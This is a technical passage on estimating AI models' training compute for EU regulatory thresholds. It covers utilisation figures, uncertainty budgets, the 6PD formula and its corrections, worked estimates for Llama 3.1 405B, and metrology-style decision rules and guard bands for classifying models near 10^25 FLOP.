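Erben and colleagues, relying on a 2022 source, put the usual MFU for language models between 20% and 60%, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% for large training runs. Several recent projects are near or below the bottom of these ranges, including the Italian language model EngGPT2 (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) and the Turkish legal models in *Mecellem Models* (2026).

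| Source and training | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, pre-training | 6,144 GB300 | 21% steady, 18% average |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, later training on longer texts | Not stated | 13.7% and 7.7% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 608 jobs | 8 to 5,888 H100 | 25% average |
| Ciarfaglia and colleagues, pre-training | Up to 512 A100 | 21% average, 31% peak |
| *Mecellem Models*, further pre-training | Up to 400 H100 | 19–21% median |
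| *Deep Ignorance*, pre-training | 128 H100 | 56% |

The highest figure comes from the smallest cluster, where chips exchange less data over a network, but cluster size alone does not determine MFU. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports a combined speed of 13 × 10^18 FLOP per second on 12,288 GB300 chips, or about 1,058 trillion per chip. That would be an MFU of 42–47%, depending on whether the chip's 16-bit peak is taken as 2,500 or 2,250 trillion, and less if the training used a faster format. However, this speed was measured with a new technique and is not an average over a complete training run.

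Model design also affects MFU. In experiments with small models, *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that average MFU fell from 35.7% with one expert to 22.0% with 32. Later training stages can have even lower MFU. Ciarfaglia and colleagues measured 14% when training on longer texts, 8% in the next stage, and less than 10% in post-training. A developer that assumed 50% for every stage would overestimate the compute used in most of the table's runs by a factor of two or more. The table doesn't include any of the largest proprietary models, whose utilisation may be higher.

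### Combining the uncertainties

Because the formula is a product, a 5% error in any one factor changes the result by 5%. When the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the developer can combine the factors' relative standard uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Uncertainties of 3% and 4%, for instance, combine to 5% rather than 7%.

The following budget compares a developer that measured utilisation with one that assumed it. The figures for chips, time and peak speed are illustrative. The first developer measured utilisation at 25%, with a standard uncertainty of 2 percentage points (8% of the measured value), which is similar to the accuracy of the chip counters in controlled tests. The second knows only that utilisation is between 20% and 60%. If it treats every value in that range as equally likely, the average is 40% and the standard deviation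 is 11.5 percentage points (29% of the average).

| Source of uncertainty | Utilisation measured | Utilisation assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1% | 1% |
| Running time | 3% | 3% |
| Peak speed | 0% (cancels out) | 5% |
| Utilisation | 8% | 29% |
| Combined standard uncertainty | 8.6% | 29.6% |
| Expanded uncertainty (× 2) | 17% | 59% |

Most of the second developer's combined uncertainty comes from utilisation. Perfect records of chips and time would reduce the total by less than one percentage point, so the developer should focus on measuring utilisation. Multiplying by 2 slightly overstates its expanded uncertainty, because the assumed range extends only 50% either side of 40%. Even so, its estimate would satisfy the Commission's 30% margin only if the margin referred to standard uncertainty. The first developer's estimate would satisfy the margin whether it referred to standard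 uncertainty or to expanded uncertainty at about 95% confidence.

This calculation does not work for errors in the same direction. Four independent random errors of 5% combine to 10%, but four factors that are each 5% too high make the result 22% too high. The developer should therefore correct for spare chips, idle time and recomputation first, and include only the remaining uncertainty in the budget. Applying one unsuitable utilisation figure to every stage of training also biases each part of the total in the same direction.

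### The Commission's Model B

Model B is the image generator whose estimate changed between the Commission's draft and final guidelines. It is one of eight reference models that the Commission used to justify the 10^23 threshold. The final calculation multiplies 200,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips by a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second and the assumed utilisation of 50%:

200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

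The result is 8% above the threshold, but it depends on the assumed 50% utilisation. At full peak speed, the chips would have performed 2.16 × 10^23 FLOP, so the total falls below 10^23 at any utilisation under about 46%. Across Erben and colleagues' range of 20–60%, the estimate runs from 0.43 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If every utilisation in that range were equally likely, the model would have about a one-in-three chance of exceeding the threshold. The range is for language models, and an image generator's utilisation may differ.

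The same assumption matters less for Model H, another reference model, because its estimated compute is well above the threshold. Training took 370,000 GPU-hours on faster H100 chips, and the Commission estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, again assuming 50% utilisation. Utilisation would have to be below about 8% to bring the model under the threshold.

EngGPT2 is a real model that can be compared with Model B. Its pre-training took about 235,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips, more than Model B's entire training. Ciarfaglia and colleagues used the measured MFU of 21% and estimated 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP for pre-training and 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP in total, little more than half the threshold. Using the Commission's 50% MFU would have put pre-training alone above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. They still classify EngGPT2 as a general-purpose model, which the guidelines allow because the threshold is only indicative.

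## Estimating from the model's design, and reconciling the two figures

A developer can avoid guessing utilisation by counting the operations that the model's design requires. In its general form, the architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes made during training by the number of operations in each pass. For many language models, this reduces to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives this formula for some large "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. One of its reference models has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training compute is about 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, still calls the formula the standard approximation.

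### Where the 6 comes from

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying inputs by parameters and adding the results. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in 2 operations per token, one multiplication and one addition.

To find how to reduce the prediction error, the computer calculates in the backward pass how the error would change if each parameter changed. This takes another multiplication and addition per parameter. The computer also calculates how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, because the calculation for the previous layer uses that result. This takes 2 more operations per parameter, so the backward pass takes 4, and adding the forward pass's 2 gives a total of 6.

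The formula leaves out the final step, updating the parameters. Epoch AI explains that this step is usually negligible because developers process a large batch of data before each update. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, processed about 16 million tokens per update for most of its training.

### Long texts

The largest item missing from the formula is usually attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier tokens in the text. The computation for attention grows with the length of the text as well as the size of the model, and leaving it out makes the formula's figure too low.

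Epoch AI lists the number of operations for each type of layer. From that list, attention adds about 6 × layers × width × text length for each training token, where width is the number of values that represent a token inside the model. This assumes that each token relates only to earlier ones, which halves the work on average. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives the dimensions of three models, from which the additions to the 6PD figure are:

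| Model | Texts of 8,192 tokens | Texts of 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 215% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8% | 123% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% | 67% |

The addition is larger for small models because their width is smaller relative to the length of the text. These percentages are upper limits if a developer packs several short documents into one sequence and stops tokens from attending to other documents, as Meta did.

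The European Commission's test for when a developer can ignore attention appears to contain a mistake. Under a footnote in the guidelines, a developer can do so if the model's number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. For an input of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is about 11,000, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that. Yet at that length, attention would add 67% to the compute even for the largest Llama model. The test makes sense if it refers to the model's width instead of its number of parameters. Dividing the input length by 12 times the width gives 4.2% for Llama 3.1 405B at 8,192 tokens, in line with the table.

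Erben and colleagues recommend the simple formula for most training, and a more detailed count if developers start training mainly on texts longer than 100,000 tokens. Given the figures for smaller models, developers near a compute threshold should calculate the compute used by attention even when their texts are much shorter than that.

### Parameters that do more or less work than the formula assumes

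For a mixture-of-experts model, P should be the number of active parameters. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, activates 40 billion for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The correct figure is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all the parameters would give 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

The formula gives too low a figure for designs that use the same parameter several times, such as image models, which often apply one small set of parameters across many parts of a picture. For these designs, Epoch AI suggests counting connections instead of parameters, at roughly 2 operations per connection in the forward pass. The formula also overcounts when the parameter total includes the table that converts each token into numbers, because looking up an entry requires no arithmetic. This table makes up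 about 0.5% of the parameters in Llama 3.1 405B and 6.5% in the 8B version.

Developers sometimes freeze part of a model and train only the rest. When Meta added image recognition to Llama 3, for instance, it trained the new image components and left the language model's parameters unchanged. A frozen parameter still takes part in the forward pass and usually has to pass error information back to earlier layers, so Erben and colleagues count 4 operations instead of 6. Their formula for a partly frozen model is:

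C ≈ (2 × trained parameters + 4 × all parameters) × D

Training a 10-billion-parameter component attached to a frozen 100-billion-parameter model takes 460 billion operations per token. The standard formula gives 660 billion when applied to all the parameters, which is 43% too high, and 60 billion when applied only to the trained ones, which is too low by a factor of almost eight. If the frozen part comes before all the trained parts, it needs no backward pass and takes only 2 operations per parameter per token.

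Erben and colleagues also suggest that the factor of 6 could fall to 0.16 for BitNet, a design that uses one-bit parameters. But they derive this from how much less energy the operations use. The Commission's rule counts all operations equally, so an operation that uses less energy still counts the same, and the factor should fall only if the design removes operations.

### Repeated data and missing stages

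D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats, which may be much larger than the number in the dataset. The European Commission's Model G was trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times over, for a total of about 10 trillion. A developer that used the dataset's size as D would underestimate training compute by a factor of 164.

The formula also covers only the stages whose tokens the developer enters. Published token counts often include only pre-training, so an outsider who relies on them will leave out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues recommend applying the formula to each stage separately, which also lets the developer use the lower factor for tokens that the model only generates.

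### Three estimates for Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is a useful test because Meta has published both its design and its hardware use. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also Meta's figure.

Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% higher. They attribute the difference to factors such as text length. Most training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5% used texts of 131,000. Applying the attention table's percentages to those shares gives almost the same result, 4.07 × 10^25 FLOP.

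Even the detailed count depends on which operations are included. A benchmarking guide from NVIDIA gives 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for each 8,192-token sequence, about 9% more than the simple formula, while the attention table puts the difference at only 4% for that length. NVIDIA's figure apparently includes the half of attention that relates tokens to later ones, which a language model does not use.

It is also unclear whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include the roughly 800 billion that Meta used to train the model on longer texts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes this training as a later stage. If the 800 billion tokens were additional, the total could be as high as 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The actual total would be somewhat lower because Meta increased the text length in six steps, so many of those tokens came from texts shorter than 131,072 tokens.

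The hardware-based estimate starts with 30.84 million GPU-hours, the figure in *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023, since updated), a survey. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a web page that reproduces Meta's model card, gives 39.3 million GPU-hours for all three models. The two smaller ones took 8.46 million of these, which leaves the same 30.84 million for the largest.

Meta reported an MFU of 38–43%, depending on the training stage. In the main configuration of 16,384 chips, each chip achieved 400 trillion FLOP per second:

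30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This assumes the chips trained at that speed for every recorded hour. Meta said more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training. If the share was exactly 90%, the estimate falls to 4.0 × 10^25.

| Method | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Simple formula | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Detailed count cited by Erben and colleagues | 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP |
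| GPU-hours, all at full training speed | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| GPU-hours, 90% at full training speed | 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

All four figures are far above 10^25, so the choice of method does not affect this model's classification. But the highest is 17% above the lowest, a difference that could change the classification of a model near the threshold.

The close agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. MFU is calculated from a count of operations per token, so multiplying it by peak speed and running time brings back the same count that the architecture-based method uses. If that count is wrong, both estimates will be wrong in the same way. Comparing them can reveal missing tokens or idle chips, but checking the count requires a separate measurement, such as one from the counters built into the chips.

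### Which approximations are small enough to ignore

The Frontier Model Forum recommends accepting any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Its examples include leaving out the token table, several minor additions and normalisations, and the small networks that choose experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Because the limit is cumulative, it avoids the loophole in the AI Office's 2025 draft.

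By this standard, the simple formula is not quite accurate enough for Llama 3.1 405B, because it leaves out about 6.4% of the detailed total. Erben and colleagues regard this difference as small. The formula would have met the standard if Meta had trained only on texts of 8,192 tokens.

The 5% rule is sensible for a model far from any threshold but less suitable close to one, because most of these omissions lower the estimate. A developer that calculates 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP after leaving out 4% of the operations would reach 1.01 × 10^25 by including them. The developer already knows the model's dimensions, so the correction takes almost no work.

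Software called a profiler can count operations automatically, but developers should check its results. Epoch AI found in 2022 that profilers worked reasonably well for the forward pass but often gave wrong figures once the backward pass was included. Erben and colleagues still recommend them for working out how much a complex model uses its parameters.

### How well the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compare the two methods for 23 models in Epoch AI's database. They report that the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, plus or minus 0.68, with an R-squared of 0.897. An R-squared of 1 would mean that all the points lay exactly on a line.

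The R-squared is weak evidence of accuracy near a threshold, because it would still be 1 if every hardware-based estimate were exactly twice the architecture-based one. The ratio is more informative, but Erben and colleagues do not say what the 0.68 represents or which method tends to give the higher figure.

Epoch AI's 2022 comparison covered only a few models. The estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7, and Epoch AI concluded that the methods tend to agree within a factor of two. The two comparisons are not fully independent, since Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla worked on both, and each relies on Epoch AI's data.

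Agreement within a factor of two does not guarantee that both estimates meet the Commission's 30% margin. If the estimates are 1.0 and 1.8, a true value of 1.28 would be within 30% of both. Once their ratio exceeds about 1.86, no true value can be within 30% of both, so at least one estimate must be outside the margin. If the 0.68 is a standard deviation and the ratios roughly follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of models would have a ratio above 1.86.

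Much of this scatter probably comes from missing information. Epoch AI usually works from public documents and often has to assume a utilisation of 30–50%. For Llama 3.1 405B, that range alone would give estimates from 3.3 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The highest is 1.67 times the lowest, a ratio almost as large as the biggest disagreement Epoch AI found in 2022. Epoch AI labels an estimate in its database "Confident" if it expects the true value to be within a factor of three, which is precise enough for studying long-term trends but not for applying a legal threshold.

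A developer has token counts, chip logs and measured utilisation, so its two estimates should be much closer. The corrected estimates for Reflection's Beam differ by about 9%, and the best two for Llama 3.1 405B by less than 2%. But two well-documented models are weak evidence. Erben and colleagues compared only models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details, so some of the scatter may come from mistakes that developers also make, such as using the wrong formula for a mixture-of-experts model. No published comparison appears to use developers' internal records.

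The Commission's Model H shows why a second estimate can be useful. It has 1 billion parameters, so by the simple formula it would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to reach the Commission's hardware-based figure of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest token count in *UberWeb*'s table of open models is 36 trillion, and the table's 1-billion-parameter model trained on 9 trillion.

If Model H also trained on 9 trillion tokens, the formula would give 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of the Commission's figure and below the 10^23 threshold. This gap could arise if the chips ran far below the assumed 50% utilisation, or spent much of their time on other work, such as running a larger teacher model. The Commission gives no token count for Model H, so its example does not contain enough information to reconcile the two figures.

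### Testing whether two estimates agree

Before combining two estimates, a developer should check whether their difference is larger than their uncertainties can explain. Laboratories use a simple test for this. If x₁ and x₂ are the estimates and u₁ and u₂ are their standard uncertainties, the test calculates:

|x₁ − x₂| ÷ (2 × √(u₁² + u₂²))

The denominator is the expanded uncertainty of the difference. A result of 1 or less means the estimates agree at about the 95% level, provided their errors are independent.

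Suppose a developer estimates 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the architecture, with a standard uncertainty of 5%, and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP from the hardware. If the developer assumed its utilisation figure, the uncertainty from the earlier budget is 29.6% and the test gives 0.65, so the estimates agree. If it measured utilisation, the uncertainty is only 8.6% and the test gives 2.1, which means the estimates disagree.

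If both estimates had a standard uncertainty of 15%, the strictest reading of the Commission's margin, the result would be 1.09 and the estimates would narrowly fail. The true value could still be within 30% of both if it were between 0.91 and 1.04, but then both estimates would have large errors in opposite directions.

A developer whose two estimates differ too much should look for the cause rather than average them, because averaging a correct figure with a mistaken one still gives a wrong answer. The hardware estimate may include spare chips or use the wrong peak speed, or the estimate from the model's design may leave out a stage of training.

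Agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence that they are accurate when they share inputs. An error in a shared input moves both estimates in the same direction, so it mostly cancels out when they are compared. For example, if both leave out the same fine-tuning stage, they can match exactly and still be too low.

### How to combine them

Erben and colleagues propose reporting both estimates, partly so that a regulator can compare them, and using their harmonic mean for the final figure. The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For 0.8 and 1.3, the three common averages are:

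| Average | Result | Compared with 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | 0.99 × 10^25 | Below |
| Geometric (the square root of the product) | 1.02 × 10^25 | Above |
| Arithmetic | 1.05 × 10^25 | Above |

The choice of average can decide the classification. The harmonic mean is the lowest of the three averages unless the estimates are equal, so using it makes a false exemption more likely and a false classification less likely. The effect is small when the estimates are close. If one estimate is 40% higher than the other, the harmonic mean is about 3% below the arithmetic mean, and if one is twice the other, it is about 11% below.

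Erben and colleagues justify the proposal only by saying that it gives "a more robust measurement". The harmonic mean is the right average for some problems, such as finding a chip's effective speed when it uses several number formats, but there is no similar reason to use it for two estimates of the same total. In the example, it gives 62% of the weight to the lower estimate simply because that estimate is lower.

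It is better to give more weight to the more precise estimate. The usual weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard uncertainty, so an estimate with half the uncertainty gets four times the weight. Errors in training compute are mostly proportional, so the developer should use percentage uncertainties and average the logarithms of the estimates. Otherwise, the lower of two estimates with the same percentage uncertainty looks more precise because its uncertainty in FLOP is smaller. If both estimates have a 15% uncertainty, weighting by the uncertainties in FLOP gives 0.94 × 10^25 FLOP, while using percentages and logarithms gives the geometric mean, 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP.

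The same two estimates can give very different weighted averages, depending on their uncertainties. If the uncertainty is 5% for the architecture estimate and 29.6% for the hardware estimate, the weighted average is 0.81 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold. If instead the developer measured utilisation carefully but kept poor token records for reinforcement learning, the hardware uncertainty might be 8.6% and the architecture uncertainty 30%. The estimates still pass the agreement test, but the weighted average rises to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas an average with fixed weights would stay the same.

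When the two figures are weighted by their uncertainties, a developer could understate the uncertainty of whichever figure it prefers. This is the best argument for a fixed formula like the one Erben and colleagues propose, which leaves less room for judgement. If a regulator wants a fixed formula, the geometric mean would be a more neutral choice than theirs.

Combining estimates also improves precision less when their errors are correlated. Two estimates with a standard uncertainty of 10% each have a combined uncertainty of 7.1% if their errors are independent, 8.7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 10% if they share all their errors. When the developer's MFU comes from the same operation count as its architecture-based estimate, the gain may be close to zero.

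### Which method to prefer

The Frontier Model Forum considers the architecture-based method "more precise and often preferable", though it accepts both. Epoch AI shares this preference. The Forum suggests that companies use hardware figures for a first check and do the detailed calculation for models that need it.

Besides its generality and confidentiality, Erben and colleagues favour the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple and because companies that rent out computing power could help confirm the figures. This preference is in tension with the annex to the same study, which uses the harmonic mean of the two methods' estimates as its final figure.

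The two sides disagree more about what matters most than about accuracy. *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 commentary in Communications of the ACM by Sevilla and two colleagues, describes the architecture-based method as generally more accurate and the hardware-based one as often easier for complex designs. Sevilla also co-wrote, with three others, the study that recommends the hardware-based method for regulation. Erben and colleagues find that the methods give similar results when all the information is available, so they can favour the one that is easier to apply and check.

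Under the current EU rules, however, their own reasoning supports a count based on the model's design. They accept that hardware records cannot show which technique used which operations, and that only such a count is detailed enough if the law treats techniques differently. The Commission's guidelines do, and some of the excluded work, such as evaluations, may run on the same chips as the main training.

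A developer close to a threshold should therefore usually use the architecture-based estimate as its main figure, including attention and counting each stage separately. The hardware-based estimate is a valuable check, especially if utilisation comes from chip counters. The developer should reverse these roles when it has reliable chip records but cannot reconstruct how many tokens each model processed, as may happen in a complicated reinforcement learning run.

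## Choosing a decision rule near the threshold

A developer whose model is close to a threshold needs a decision rule as well as an estimate and its uncertainty. Suppose two developers each correctly calculate an estimate of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, with the same uncertainty. One compares only its estimate with the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it does not notify the European Commission. The other also considers the uncertainty and notifies, because the true figure could easily be above the threshold.

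Testing laboratories have this problem whenever a result falls close to a limit. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for their work, requires a laboratory that declares a pass or fail to define its decision rule, agree it with the customer and document the risk of a wrong decision. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) explains how to choose a rule. ILAC was the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies until a successor took over its work on 1 January 2026, according to APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC*.

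ILAC expects the parties to agree on the decision rule before measuring, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one. Similarly, a developer that chose its rule after estimating a model's training compute could pick whichever rule exempted the model.

### Three rules for one limit

The standard reference on decision rules is the guide JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) also publishes as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). In the guide, an item "conforms" if its true value lies within the permitted limits. For training compute, a model conforms if it is at or below the threshold. The developer of a model above the threshold has more duties, but the model is not defective or unlawful.

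The guide describes three rules:

- Simple acceptance compares the estimate directly with the threshold. A model estimated at 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP counts as below, and one estimated at 1.01 × 10^25 counts as above.
- Guarded acceptance puts the decision point below the threshold. A model counts as below only if its estimate is lower than the threshold by at least the guard band.
- Guarded rejection puts the decision point above the threshold. A model counts as above only if its estimate is higher than the threshold by at least the guard band.

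A band below the threshold reduces false exemptions, whose risks fall mainly on the public, while a band above it reduces false classifications, which burden the developer. Moving the decision point in either direction reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. OIML explains that reducing both requires a more precise measurement.

### The probability of exceeding the threshold

If errors follow a normal distribution and the estimate is the only evidence, the probability that true training compute exceeds the threshold is:

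P = Φ((E − T) ÷ (u × E))

E is the estimate, T is the threshold, and u is the standard uncertainty as a fraction of E. The function Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability.

If the Commission's 30% margin is an expanded uncertainty, the standard uncertainty is 15%, or 0.135 × 10^25 FLOP for an estimate of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is then 0.74 standard deviations above the estimate, and the probability that the true compute exceeds it is 23%. The table also shows the results for expanded uncertainties of 5% and 40%.

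| Estimate (10^25 FLOP) | 5% uncertainty | 30% uncertainty | 40% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Under 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.80 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 11% |
| 0.90 | Under 0.1% | 23% | 29% |
| 0.95 | 2% | 36% | 40% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.05 | 97% | 62% | 59% |
| 1.10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 1.20 | Over 99.9% | 87% | 80% |
| 1.30 | Over 99.9% | 94% | 88% |

At 5% uncertainty, the classification is in serious doubt only if the estimate is within about 4% of the threshold. At 30%, an estimate 10% below the threshold still has almost a one-in-four chance of being on the wrong side of it. If the estimate is exactly 10^25, more precision doesn't help. The same percentages apply to California's and New York's thresholds if the estimates are read as multiples of 10^26.

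The probabilities in the table depend on what the Commission means by 30%. If the margin is a standard uncertainty, the probability that the true compute exceeds the threshold rises from 23% to 36% for an estimate of 0.9 × 10^25, and from 0.2% to 8% for an estimate of 0.7 × 10^25.

The choice of distribution matters less. Errors in training compute are mostly proportional, so a lognormal distribution would be more realistic, but using one changes the figures in the 30% column by at most about two percentage points. The relative change is larger far from the threshold, where 0.2% becomes 0.9%.

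Many developers will not need this calculation, because an upper bound is enough. Chen and colleagues calculated their total as if the chips had run at peak speed, and it was well below 10^25 FLOP even with a generous allowance for the original model's training. This method is less useful near the threshold. If chips run at 40% utilisation, the bound is 2.5 times the actual figure, so it can show that a model is below the threshold only if training used less than 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

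### How wide to make a guard band

A developer or regulator can also start with the risk it will accept and calculate the decision point. The formulas are:

Band below the threshold: E = T ÷ (1 + z × u)

Band above the threshold: E = T ÷ (1 − z × u)

Here z is the number of standard deviations for the chosen level of confidence, such as 1.65 for 95%.

OIML applies the second formula to speeding tickets. A police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h. This confidence level corresponds to a z of 3.09, so they should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. If an estimate of training compute has a standard uncertainty of 15%, it would have to be 1.86 × 10^25 FLOP, 86% above the threshold, to give the same confidence that a model exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

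Manufacturers usually choose a less strict rule. ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking manufactured parts, sets a default confidence of 95%. The 2017 edition (available in Bureau of Indian Standards, *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)*, 2023) is listed as current (ISO, *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)*, 2017). Earlier editions used a band of twice the standard uncertainty. According to the Bureau's text, such fixed bands can be wider than 95% confidence requires, which raises production costs unnecessarily.

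The next table converts common guard bands into decision points for the EU threshold, where U is an expanded uncertainty of 30%. The bands and risks come from ILAC, except for the band of 0.83 U above the threshold, which comes from ISO 14253-1.

| Guard band | Highest risk of a wrong decision | Decision point (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 U below | 0.16% false exemption | 0.69 |
| U below | 2.5% false exemption | 0.77 |
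| 0.83 U below | 5% false exemption | 0.80 |
| None (simple acceptance) | 50% either way | 1.00 |
| 0.83 U above | 5% false classification | 1.33 |
| U above | 2.5% false classification | 1.43 |

These risks apply to a model exactly at the decision point. A model estimated at 0.6 × 10^25 would have a much lower risk of false exemption under any of the rules.

A guard band can depend on each developer's own uncertainty or be the same for everyone. An individual band below the threshold rewards careful measurement. A developer with an expanded uncertainty of 5% could treat its model as exempt up to 0.96 × 10^25 FLOP, while one with 40% could do so only up to 0.75 × 10^25. An individual band above the threshold rewards imprecise measurement, because the first developer's model would count as above the threshold from 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, but the second's only from 1.49 × 10^25.

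According to ILAC, the World Anti-Doping Agency bases its guard band on the largest uncertainty it accepts from any laboratory, so a less precise laboratory does not get a wider band. A fixed band for compute would work the same way, but in practice it would amount to moving the threshold.

### What a margin of 30% allows

The Commission's guidelines define the margin as 30% of the reported estimate. If 30% is an outer limit on the error, the true figure must lie between 0.7 and 1.3 times the estimate. A model is then certain to be under the 10^25 FLOP threshold only if its estimate is below about 0.77 × 10^25 (1/1.3), and certain to be over it only if its estimate is above about 1.43 × 10^25 (1/0.7). For any estimate in between, the model could be on either side.

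A provider could therefore report just under 10^25 and be within the margin even if the true figure was almost 1.3 × 10^25. The margin does not raise the legal threshold, so the model would still exceed it.

If the margin were instead 30% of the true value, a report just under the threshold would be compatible with a true figure of up to 1.43 × 10^25. Under the Commission's wording, a provider can report up to 43% more than the true value but at most 23% less, so the wording is somewhat stricter on underestimates than it first appears.

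Rounding to two significant figures can add to the error. If a provider rounded its estimate before comparing it with the threshold, 1.049 × 10^25 would become 1.0 × 10^25 and count as below the threshold. The true figure could be as high as 1.36 × 10^25 with the estimate still within the margin.

Even if the provider compares the unrounded estimate with the threshold, the Commission sees only the rounded figure. A reported 1.1 × 10^25 could come from any estimate between 1.05 and 1.15 × 10^25. At 30% uncertainty, the probability of exceeding the threshold would be between 62% and 81%.

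Just above the threshold, rounding adds a standard uncertainty of about 2.9%. This barely affects an estimate with a standard uncertainty of 15%, which rises to 15.3%, but it raises a standard uncertainty of 2.5% to 3.8%, so careful developers lose the most precision. Asking for three significant figures would solve this with no real extra burden.

### Modified models: dividing one estimate by another

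The one-third test for a company that modifies another company's model depends on two uncertain numbers, its own training compute and the original model's. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the relative standard uncertainty of the ratio is approximately:

√(u₁² + u₂²)

Suppose a company estimates that it used 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model originally trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The ratio is 0.30, just under a third. If each estimate has a standard uncertainty of 15%, the ratio has a standard uncertainty of 21%, or an expanded uncertainty of 42%, and the probability that the true ratio exceeds a third is about 31%.

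The uncertain range is even wider if each estimate can be wrong by up to 30%. If the company's own estimate is too low and the original model's is too high, the true ratio could be up to 1.86 times the estimated one (1.3 ÷ 0.7). Estimated ratios between about 18% and 62% could therefore fall on either side of the limit.

The original model's compute will usually be the less certain figure, because a modifier has its own chip records but may have to rely on an outsider's estimate for the original. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of three even in estimates it labels "Confident". With an error that large in the original's compute, an estimated ratio of one third could correspond to a true ratio anywhere from one ninth to one.

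The Commission's fixed fallback removes the uncertainty about the original model's compute, but it is usually stricter. For Llama 3.1 405B, the earlier estimates put a third of the original compute at 1.3–1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the fallback for a model with systemic risk is 0.33 × 10^25 FLOP. A modifier therefore has a strong reason to make its own estimate. The Commission applies the 30% margin to that estimate too, so one that could be off by a factor of three would not be good enough. As with other estimates, though, the test is the modifier's own best judgement.

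### One model or many

The probability of misclassifying one model, given its compute estimate, is its specific risk. A regulator may be more interested in how many mistakes a rule produces across all models, which metrologists call global or average risk.

OIML gives the example of a machine that makes electrical resistors, 10% of which are outside the specification. The manufacturer tests each one using a small guard band. In an average batch of 100, the manufacturer accepts 84, including one faulty one, and rejects 16, including seven good ones. ILAC warns that a rule with an average risk of 2% can still pass an individual item whose own risk is close to 50%.

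Calculating average risk requires a prior distribution, which describes how common different true values are before measurement. If very few models are close to the threshold, even a poor rule will make few mistakes. The resistor manufacturer can obtain a prior by measuring a large sample precisely, but nobody has an equivalent sample of AI models.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) provides a rough starting point. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26, so the number fell by a factor of 15 for each tenfold increase in compute. If the same pattern holds on both sides of the EU threshold, and errors are proportional with a standard uncertainty of 15%, the expected numbers of mistakes are:

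| Rule | Decision point (10^25 FLOP) | False exemptions | False classifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band below | 0.80 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Simple acceptance | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| Band above | 1.33 | 8 | 0.1 |

Simple acceptance would miss about two of the 30 models above the threshold. The lower band would almost eliminate these mistakes but would wrongly classify about ten models. Reducing the expanded uncertainty from 30% to 5% would work better than either band. With simple acceptance, it would cut each kind of mistake to about a third of a model.

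The comparison between the rules is more reliable than the counts, which are old and rely on outsiders' estimates. Two models above 10^26 are too few to establish a pattern. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* cautions that its estimates do not translate directly into the number of models the Act covers. The pattern would not hold if developers deliberately aimed for training compute just below the threshold.

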